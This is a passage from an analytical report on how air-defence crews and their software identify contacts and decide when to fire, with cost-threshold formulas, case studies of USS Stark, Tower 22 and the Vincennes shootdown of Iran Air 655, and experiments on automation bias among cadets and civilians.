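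Using a single false alarm rate is also a simplification. A ballistic missile moves so differently from a jet that a 1 per cent rate is probably far too high for distinguishing those two. Anti-radiation missiles are easier to confuse with jets, but the Defense Science Board's summary doesn't include a count of them.

Patriot's actual record was much better than 2.4 per cent, since only two of the 11 American engagements in Hawley's count hit friendly aircraft. But the count includes only cases where Patriot fired, and crews may have rejected many false labels before firing. Without knowing how many, nobody can work out the software's own error rate.

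### How sure a crew should be before it fires

Let p be the probability that an object is an attacker. If the crew fires, it does harm when the object turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Firing costs less when:

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

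If the two errors are equally bad, the crew should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50 per cent. Suppose instead that the crew counts only lives, and that failing to fire on an attacker would kill 37 people, as it did on Stark. If the object, when not an attacker, would be a friendly jet with two people aboard, the threshold is 2 ÷ 39, or about 5 per cent. If it would be an airliner carrying 290, the threshold is 290 ÷ 327, or about 89 per cent. So a crew needs to know how likely an attack is and what the object would be if it were not an attacker.

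Few commanders would accept the 5 per cent figure. A crew that fired whenever the probability of an attack was just above 5 per cent would hit a friendly jet about 19 times out of 20, and could hardly say that it reasonably believed an attack was imminent, as the model rules by Cole and colleagues require. The formula also counts only immediate deaths, so it ignores later harm, such as retaliation for a mistaken shot or the loss of a ship that was protecting others. It assumes that every shot hits, but a ship's missile is more likely to hit a large, slow airliner than a small missile just above the waves, so the true threshold is somewhat higher. The formula is better for showing which way a threshold should move than for setting one.

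### What a wartime alert changes

In odds, the same rule is to fire when:

prior odds × likelihood ratio > C(false alarm) ÷ C(miss)

An alert can change both the prior odds of an attack and how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that on a quiet day the odds of an attack are 1 to 4,000 and a false alarm would be four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold for firing is 80 per cent. The evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 16,000 to reach it. Then an intelligence warning of a raid raises the prior odds to 1 to 100. The authorities close the airspace to airliners, and commanders judge a false alarm to be only a quarter as bad as a miss, so the threshold drops to 20 per cent. A likelihood ratio of 25 is now enough. A missing IFF reply would have been far too weak the day before, but with reliable equipment it could now justify a shot by itself.

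Both adjustments are reasonable if the facts behind them are true. If the warning is false and the odds of an attack are still 1 to 4,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25 raises the probability of an attack to only 0.6 per cent. If airliners are still flying, as they were over Tehran when flight 752 took off, a false alarm would do as much harm as before.

War doesn't necessarily make attackers a larger share of the traffic, either. The 4,000-to-1 ratio comes from an invasion in which the coalition flew large numbers of its own aircraft. Designers can also count an alert twice by mistake. The simulation by Calfee and Rowe lowers its threshold for "hostile" as the alert level rises. If its designers had done this because attacks were more likely, also giving each track extra points for the alert would have counted the same information twice.

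### The time budget

A crew can work out how long it has to decide:

time to decide = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − reaction time

The minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which the ship's missile can still destroy the attacker. Reaction time is the time needed for every step except judgement: forming a firm track, passing the order, launching the missile and flying it to the intercept point.

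Suppose an anti-ship missile appears over the horizon 12 nautical miles away, travelling at 600 knots, or ten nautical miles a minute. It will reach a minimum intercept range of two nautical miles in 60 seconds. If forming a track takes 10 seconds, passing the order and launching takes 8, and the interceptor's flight takes 7, the captain has 35 seconds to decide. Reserving another 15 seconds for a second shot in case the first misses would leave 20.

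At twice the speed, the attacker would cover the ten miles in 30 seconds, and the crew would have 5 seconds to decide instead of 35, because its reaction time would be the same. Slow equipment also leaves less time to decide. Some early drone interceptors took uncomfortably long to get ready for launch, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

The budget helps explain how the US Army now divides the work between Patriot's crews and its software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. People therefore make the final decision on aircraft, where mistaking a friend for an enemy is likely. But the software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and a similar error today could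 put a friendly jet in the category that crews usually engage automatically.

### When a few more seconds are worth it

As long as the probability of an attack is below the firing threshold, the crew has no reason to shoot, and watching costs nothing until the deadline. The harder case is a crew that already has enough evidence to fire but could get more by waiting. It should wait if:

p × (intercept chance lost) × C(miss) < (1 − p) × (share of harmless objects cleared) × C(false alarm)

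Suppose that 60 of every 100 contacts are attackers, and that letting an attacker through is as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. Firing now would stop 80 per cent of attackers. Firing in ten seconds would stop only 70 per cent, but by then a further check would have cleared half of the harmless aircraft and none of the attackers. Per 100 contacts, waiting would let 6 more attackers through and spare 20 harmless aircraft, so the crew should wait. If those ten seconds took the ship close to its firing deadline and cut the chance of an intercept to 10 per cent, waiting would let 42 more attackers through and spare the same 20 aircraft, so the crew should fire at once.

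This holds only if the extra seconds bring new information. Another radar sweep of an aircraft flying straight along an air route adds almost none. A second IFF query, a call to a neighbouring unit or waiting to see whether the aircraft turns where an airliner should could settle whether it is hostile.

Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report for the Center for Naval Analyses, argues for "tactical patience". As Brookings describes it, forces would accept more risk to their uncrewed machines and let them move closer to find out whether a threat is real. In the formula, a miss would then mean losing only the machine, so the threshold for firing rises and waiting does less harm. This makes sense for a drone boat on patrol, but much less for a frigate with a full crew or a battery protecting a city.

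Crews can also gain time by starting slow preparations early, such as manning empty stations or turning the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire. They can reverse these steps if the contact proves harmless. But they need to know which steps are reversible, since an order to ready the launchers probably led to the Patriot shot that killed Nathan White in 2003.

### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

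Iraq and Iran were at war in 1987, and Iraqi jets regularly flew south over the Persian Gulf to attack ships. Stark was patrolling in international waters outside both countries' declared war zones. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) released a censored copy of his report under the Freedom of Information Act. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes Sharp's report as more authoritative than a parallel inquiry by a House committee that interviewed only enlisted sailors.

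The crew understood the danger fairly well. Briefers had told them that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant risk. Iraqi jets had flown two attack runs against shipping that morning. In the evening, an American surveillance plane reported another aircraft as "unidentified, assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence in his absence, to watch it closely. Brindel went to his cabin shortly before 21:00.

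The U.S. Navy report gives times to the nearest minute:

| Time | Iraqi aircraft | Stark's crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Approaching | An operator predicts that it will pass within 4 nautical miles |
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | The operator asks to send a radio warning; the tactical action officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody in the combat information centre notices |
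| 21:07 | Fires an Exocet missile | The tactical action officer sees the turn, sends for the captain and orders warnings |
| 21:08 | Fires a second Exocet | An operator sends two warnings; a sailor leaves to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | About 10 miles away | A fire-control radar locks on to the aircraft; both missiles hit the ship |

The tactical action officer had assumed that the jet would fly harmlessly past, as others had, and gave little or no thought to an attack. Yet the crew knew that this type of jet could carry the Exocet, which had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, so the jet was already within range when it turned. A crew that waited for the turn as proof of intent might have had no time left to stop the launch. Stark's crew also missed the turn, and lost two more minutes.

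Once the first missile was in the air, the crew had about two minutes to stop it, and the ship was not ready. Nobody was operating the weapons control officer's controls, and the second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, was sitting in that officer's seat. The technician who operated the ship's close-in gun had gone to the toilet. The gun stayed on standby throughout the attack, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. Brindel believed the ship was at alert level yellow, but the watch thought it was at white, a lower one.

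Sharp blamed serious command failures and concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Most of his opinions are blacked out in the released copy, so outsiders cannot follow his reasoning. The close-in gun had sometimes failed one of its tests, and nobody can be sure it would have stopped an Exocet, which flies just below the speed of sound and a few feet above the water, as *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy* describes. Decoys and a working gun would at least have given the ship a chance to defend itself.

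It is less clear that the crew should have shot down the jet. At 43 miles the probability of an attack was low, and most such flights had passed without harming an American ship. But the formula for weighing errors applies to every action, not just firing. If a needless radio warning does a thousandth as much harm as failing to respond to an attack, a crew should send one whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.1 per cent. Calling the captain, filling the empty seats and arming the decoys would have done about as little harm. The tactical action officer could have ordered all of this at 21:03 even while thinking an attack very unlikely.

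The pilot said he attacked by radar in the dark, did not hear the warnings and learned only the next day that the ship was American. If this is true, the crew may have been right that Iraq did not mean to attack an American warship, but that did not protect them from a pilot who did not know whose ship he was attacking. Commanders soon changed the rules of engagement in the region, and American sailors still had Stark in mind when USS Vincennes arrived there the following year.

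### Tower 22, 28 January 2024

Tower 22 was in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq, and housed about 350 troops. The drone hit their living quarters at 05:35, killing William Rivers, Kennedy Sanders and Breonna Moffett and wounding more than 70 others. Public accounts of what went wrong changed twice.

A day after the attack, two American officials said the defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for an American surveillance drone that was returning at the same time, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. This was plausible because a radar operator could not have learned much from the size of the echo. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) notes that militias in the region were flying drones similar in size and range to the American ScanEagle and Shadow.

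About a week later, an initial military assessment suggested that the defenders had probably never detected the drone because it flew too low. Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* that this appeared to undermine the earlier story.

The Army's full investigation contradicts both versions. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of it, based on more than 4,500 pages, over half of which the Army withheld. At about 05:31 the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team was following the American drone as it came in to land, and had pointed the base's surveillance camera at it. Nobody assessed the unknown object. Members of the team told investigators they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

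So the first reports were right that the American drone played a part, but it seems to have done so by distracting the team. The published findings don't show that anyone mistook the attacking drone for it. Better IFF would help a crew avoid confusing two drones only if the crew examined the second one. The attackers may also have timed the attack to coincide with the landing.

Tower 22 had electronic equipment to jam or divert drones but no weapon that could shoot one down, so the urgent decision was whether to order everyone to take cover. If the order had been given, 350 people would have lost some sleep. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a report that a channel linked to local militias was discussing a drone attack, so it should have needed even less evidence to give the order. Four minutes was probably enough for many of them to reach a bunker.

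The night crew's radars could not distinguish drones from other objects, and if the crew had sounded the alarm for every bird, the troops would soon have stopped taking shelter. Investigators also found that the crew was exhausted after long shifts, had inadequate drills and did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. They still concluded that the attack was most likely preventable.

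Commanders above them had relied on a base rate. An official told Horton and colleagues that 99 per cent of attacks by Iranian-backed groups had been on bases in Iraq and Syria, so Tower 22 seemed relatively safe. Four months before the attack, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East refused the base an air defence system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It also refused a better radar. Sending the few available systems where most attacks occurred was defensible, but attackers choose their targets, and a base left weakly defended because it has seen few attacks may attract the next one.

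The Army made a similar judgement before the war with Iran in 2026, when it moved an operations centre in Kuwait to Port Shuaiba, a commercial port it thought Iran would be less likely to attack. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six soldiers there, about 20 minutes after an all-clear had brought them out of their bunkers. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the Army found that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. Because there was no track to classify, a lower threshold for firing or taking cover could not have saved them.

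## How a crew under stress reads a contact

Just over a year after Stark's crew underestimated a real attacker, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes, in the same gulf, mistook an airliner for one. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving at their ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, and its data tapes survived, so investigators could compare what the screens had shown with what the crew believed.

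The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Dotterway (1992), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, points out that nobody recorded the internal voice circuit on which the crew passed their reports, so accounts of what they said to one another in the last minutes come mostly from memory.

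### A shared airfield and a holiday warning

American warships began escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. They fought Iranian forces on 18 April 1988, when Iranian F-4 jets took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Iran moved at least one F-14 there on 25 June. Intelligence officers then warned ships to expect retaliation for recent Iraqi victories, and possibly an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

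Iran's F-14s had no equipment for attacking ships when the United States delivered them. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, notes in *The Fog of War* that there was no intelligence that Iran had added any, though analysts thought it possible. Task force orders required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas had that label before anyone had studied its behaviour.

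### Seven minutes

The times below are Zulu, three and a half hours behind Bandar Abbas. At about 03:30 the frigate Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian Revolutionary Guard gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. Vincennes sent its helicopter to watch the boats, and at 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported gunfire, with flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. The captain, Will Rogers, took both warships towards the boats at high speed. Two boats turned towards him, which he read as hostile intent. He asked for and got permission to fire, and the ships opened fire at 06:43. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

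Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. The control tower did not warn its pilot about the battle ahead.

| Time | Airliner, from the recordings | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet | Radar detects it; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
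| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | First warning on the military emergency frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | First warning on the civil emergency frequency; the supervisor announces an F-14; a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | Rogers tells his superior he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers holds fire and orders a fire-control radar onto it |
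| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Operators report a descent; Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

The first of two missiles left the ship at 06:54:22 and hit the airliner 21 seconds later, eight miles away at 13,500 feet. Investigators estimated the times of some of the crew's actions, but the airliner's positions come from the tapes.

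The mistaken identification began with one radio reply. As the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, the supervisor set his IFF equipment to accept replies from that range. The setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He then saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield, because the weather that morning carried radio waves unusually far along the sea surface. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II, and this one sent the civil code 6760 throughout.

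Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, but the operator there denied it. If he was right, the crew may have treated a single mistaken reading as two independent reports.

The crew did not catch the mistake from the airline schedule. Dotterway writes that the supervisor ruled out flight 655 because it was running so late. Cox also blames the darkness of the room and a time-zone difference.

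Rogers told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that an F-14 was approaching. Less, who had no live data to check the identification, agreed that Rogers could fire but told him to warn the aircraft first. At about the same time, an officer on Vincennes saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

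Fogarty counted five warnings to the aircraft on the military frequency and four on the civil one, the last of them from the frigate Sides. Cox counts seven military warnings and three civil ones. Most of the military warnings addressed an Iranian fighter or F-14, so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and the air traffic controllers to monitor the civil emergency frequency. American ships in the Gulf had only one radio of the type civil controllers used, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour, so the crew had no quick way to ask those controllers about the flight.

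The gunfight kept interrupting the crew. When the forward gun jammed at 06:50, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. One operator pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar more than 20 times because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons. The system did not assign a fire-control radar to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the key. Yet his air defence adviser remembered the aircraft veering towards Montgomery after the order to illuminate it with radar, as if in response.

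### The recordings and the crew's reports

| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb from 900 to 13,500 feet | A climb, then a descent; several people remembered about 7,800 feet near the launch |
| IFF code | Civil Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Military Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Speed | Rising to 385 knots | Rising to 445 or 450 knots |
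| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles west of its centre line | Off the centre line, turning towards Montgomery and into an attack position |

The crew were partly right about speed and route. The aircraft was accelerating, as airliners do when they climb, and it was off the centre line of the airway. Rogers found its position suspicious because the airliners he had seen kept close to the centre line. One of the ship's large displays showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide.

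The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, about half a minute after the missile hit it. Fogarty concluded that one operator's memory of 7,800 feet came from that moment. The ship's message later that day reported an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Formal hearings began ten days after the shootdown, so some witnesses may have been repeating a version they had already discussed or read.

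Dotterway tabulates 18 altitudes that witnesses remembered. Seven of the eight from before 06:53 are too high, and the last nine are all too low. Witnesses who remembered a dive and unconsciously adjusted the numbers to fit might well produce that pattern, but random misreadings probably would not.

### What the rest of the evidence was worth

Fogarty listed 16 reasons for Rogers's decision, and several of them applied equally well to an airliner. The aircraft ignored warnings, but the task force had briefed arriving ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so silence on that frequency had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ship detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. That should have counted slightly against its being a fighter, but the crew knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. The aircraft was also heading straight for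 the ship, because the airway to Dubai passed almost directly overhead.

An F-14 was still a reasonable first guess. One patrol a day had flown from Bandar Abbas over the previous eight days, and on three of the last four days it began at 07:00, 13 minutes after flight 655's take-off time. Ten civil flights were due to leave the airport on 3 July, but only flight 655 was due to cross the Gulf. So a southbound aircraft at that hour was about as likely to be an F-14 as an airliner, before anyone looked at its altitude or IFF.

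But none of those eight F-14 patrols had attacked a ship, so even a correct identification would have left the crew largely unsure of the aircraft's intent. The gunfight made an attack more likely, since Iranian jets had flown during the battle in April, but nobody could have reliably estimated by how much.

### USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. The captain of Sides, David Carlson, had a missile-control radar pointed at the aircraft and saw no reaction. He judged it harmless because of how far from Sides it would pass, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. After noting an altitude of 11,000 feet, he turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane further west.

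Two of Carlson's crew recognised the aircraft as a regular airline flight and said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. Another crew member described people shouting about a commercial aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson decided it was an airliner but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed the cruiser had better information. The U.S. Department of Defense report is less clear on this. Carlson's point about the F-14's weapons would have mattered only if he still thought the aircraft might be an F-14.

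The crew of Sides had an easier task because the aircraft was flying past them and they were not fighting gunboats. But they saw the climb correctly with a less capable radar, so the mistake on Vincennes cannot have come from a lack of data.

### Expectation, or two numbers mixed up

Fogarty attributed the reported descent to "scenario fulfilment", which means reading ambiguous data as signs of an attack one already expects. He had asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the tapes and the testimony disagreed so sharply. They concluded that stress and fixation on the task had probably led the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the senior officers, to unconsciously distort what he saw. According to Fogarty's reconstruction, the coordinator's reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began to report a descent whenever the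 circuit was free, and towards the end he was shouting.

The coordinator's console showed the altitude rising, which supports this explanation. He had also queried the aircraft again after the report of a military reply, received only the civil code, and still believed the aircraft was an F-14. But the medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and their diagnosis would be hard to disprove because almost any error that made the aircraft seem to be attacking could count as scenario fulfilment.

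Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or swapped the two numbers on his screen. Crist wrote that the reported rate of descent was 1,000 feet per mile, exactly the rate that results from reading each mile of range as 1,000 feet of altitude. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the recorded altitude was 12,950 feet. At 12 miles, the range and the altitude in thousands of feet were nearly the same number, so they would have been easy to confuse.

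This makes a mix-up of range and altitude the most likely source of the false descent. Expectation probably helped the error go unnoticed, because an operator who thought he was watching an airliner climb would have been surprised by a falling number and looked again.

### The reassigned track number

Rogers gave Dotterway a different explanation. Vincennes had first numbered the aircraft 4474, while Sides had reported it as 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number and read him the data for the A-6, which was descending at high speed.

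The recordings confirm part of this. At 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the aircraft with that number, an A-6, was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots, so the A-6 is a good explanation for the 445 or 450 knots that the crew remembered. Fogarty dismissed a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this doesn't address Rogers's account, which concerns 4474.

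The timing is a stronger objection, because the A-6's track, 4474, disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up. In Fogarty's reconstruction, the altitude reports to Rogers went wrong at about 06:53:45, and the track was gone by then. The A-6's data could have first led the crew to believe the aircraft was fast and diving, but it could not have been the source of the later reports of falling altitude.

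Dotterway's statistical argument for a second aircraft is weak. She set aside the remembered altitudes that agreed with the recordings, found a clear descent in the rest, and matched it to the A-6. But most of the rest were low figures from the last minute, so they would have shown a descent whatever had caused them. Cox presents the track-number explanation as fact, while *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written more than five years after the shootdown, treats it as one possible factor.

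### The screens, the captain and the warning

Vincennes had four large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the position, course and label of every track. Altitude appeared only as a number on small readouts at the consoles. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his large screen and left the readouts to people he considered better trained to use them, so he could learn of the climb only if someone told him.

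These undisputed equipment limits explain only why the error went uncorrected. The console directly in front of Rogers's air defence adviser showed the true altitude, but the adviser passed on the reports of a descent as fact. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

Other officers blamed Rogers himself. According to Cox, Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because Rogers handled it aggressively, and he had repeatedly asked Less for a more active role. That morning he took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station until the destroyer squadron commander ordered him back. After the report of gunfire, he turned towards the gunboats again. The boats were in Iranian waters, and Cox thinks their short burst at the helicopter was probably a warning. In Fogarty's timeline, however, the squadron commander directed Vincennes north at 04:12.

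Cox's account helps explain why the ship was fighting beneath an airway, but it does much less to explain why the crew misread the aircraft. Rogers was fairly careful in dealing with the aircraft. He asked for agreement to fire, waited when it reached 20 miles, and let it come eight miles closer before turning the key.

The air defence adviser admitted in testimony that the warning of a holiday attack and the arrival of F-14s had affected his judgement. Recent experience also gave the crew reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those aircraft were Iranian military ones. Only two of the aircraft challenged were airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week.

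The Vincennes crew reasonably took the warning into account, but they probably counted it several times, because it also made them readier to accept the military IFF reply, the turn and the descent. Each of these then seemed to be fresh evidence of the attack they had been warned about.

The two superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, since a silent aircraft was still closing on a ship in combat. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, which is hard to reconcile with Crowe's view. Rogers had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because the evidence that the aircraft was a fighter was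 incomplete. A correct report that it was above 12,000 feet and still climbing could plausibly have made him hesitate again.

### Recognising a pattern, then building a story

Experienced people under time pressure tend to recognise a situation as familiar, recall a response that usually works, imagine carrying it out, and act if they foresee no problem. They seldom compare several options. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders, called this process recognition-primed decision making. It is fast and usually works well, but because the response follows from the first classification, a mistake there affects everything afterwards. Once Vincennes's officers had mistaken the contact for an attacking F-14, they had little left to decide except when to fire.

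Fogarty recommended that the Navy study the effects of stress on crews with highly sophisticated command systems. Crist wanted to include stress in battle simulations and measure how it affected the players. The Navy then funded a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers interviewed officers from Aegis ships about real incidents and ran simulated incidents. They found that officers put most of their effort into working out what was happening and much less into comparing possible responses. Officers usually matched a contact's features to a pattern they knew. When no pattern fit, they built a story to connect the features.

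People who have settled on a story can explain away a great deal of conflicting evidence, as the officers described by Liebhaber and Feher did with readings that did not fit. Each fact about flight 655 that did not suit a fighter had a ready explanation. A fighter might send a civil IFF code as a disguise, fly in an airway to hide among airliners, and keep its radar off to avoid detection. Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and followed civil routes before, so these explanations were plausible.

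Explaining away several facts greatly changes the odds. Suppose that an F-14 and an airliner are equally likely at first, and that each of three independent observations is five times as likely with an airliner. Together, the observations should reduce the odds of an F-14 to 1 to 125, a probability of less than 1 per cent. An officer who finds an excuse to ignore each observation still thinks the probability is 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the error is realistic because each excuse seems reasonable by itself.

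It is harder to say how much of this was due to stress. The repeated button presses and the shouting suggest that stress played a considerable part, and Sides's crew, who were under less pressure, read the altitude correctly. Dotterway argues that Fogarty overstated the importance of stress and that the crew mainly lacked a way to detect and correct errors. Her argument does not depend on the A-6, because a confused operator could have mixed up range and altitude even without stress.

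The crew's training had not prepared them well for this task. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, they picked out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic mainly by using encrypted IFF, which cannot identify an airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had complained that operational tests of Aegis had never put crews under realistic stress.

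Rogers had also unintentionally weakened the checks on his air defence team. He moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him as his adviser and also gave him the radio link to the task force. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defence, and the information coordinator, who thought this officer weak, began to take the lead. The adviser had served aboard for five years and trusted the team, telling investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

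## What a human supervisor can catch

The air defence adviser on Vincennes passed on reports of a dive that his own console contradicted. Armed forces keep people in the firing sequence so that someone can stop such mistakes, including a machine's. To do this, a supervisor needs evidence independent of the machine's, enough time to examine it, the skill to interpret it and the authority to refuse. If any is missing, approval becomes a formality. Some people are also better at this than others. In an experiment reported in 2026, military cadets followed a machine's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age.

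### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose software wrongly labels one friendly jet in 100 as hostile. An officer who can call the jet's controllers might miss one in ten of those errors, which would reduce the combined error rate to one jet in 1,000. If the officer instead checks the label against the same display the software used, with the same missing IFF reply, nearly every wrong label will look right. The error rate then stays close to one in 100, even though a person has approved every shot.

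Sometimes available evidence does not reach the person who needs it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February 2026. Investigators found that the people involved had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that military computer systems had not exchanged data.

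Too little time can have the same effect as too little evidence. An officer may need four seconds to read a recommendation, eight to call up the raw track and compare it, and three to cancel the shot. With 15 seconds, the officer can check the recommendation and still cancel. With 10, the officer can read and cancel but not compare, so has little reason to cancel and will almost always let the system fire.

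Even with time and good data, an officer can catch the system's mistakes only by knowing what they look like. Nobody had taught this to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

A supervisor can also have formal authority to reject the machine's label but little incentive to use it. An officer who expects to be punished for letting a missile through, but not for confirming a false label, has a strong reason to confirm. Commanders cannot easily spot this problem by counting refusals, because even careful supervisors rarely need to refuse a label when the machine is accurate.

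### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each person learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with partly hidden features. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

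The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right and so could not mislead anyone. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

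The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who would have scored about 50 per cent by guessing. Many civilians therefore had little skill with which to check the advice. But the gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at this task probably doesn't fully explain it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI caused the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. In addition, the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became common in between.

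The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well judged. Considering how well an adviser has been tested is a good habit, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others, so relying on the description did not help.

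### Earlier experiments

The civilian data came from a larger survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, did the same aircraft task. The survey examined how a person's background in AI affects their reliance on it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most.

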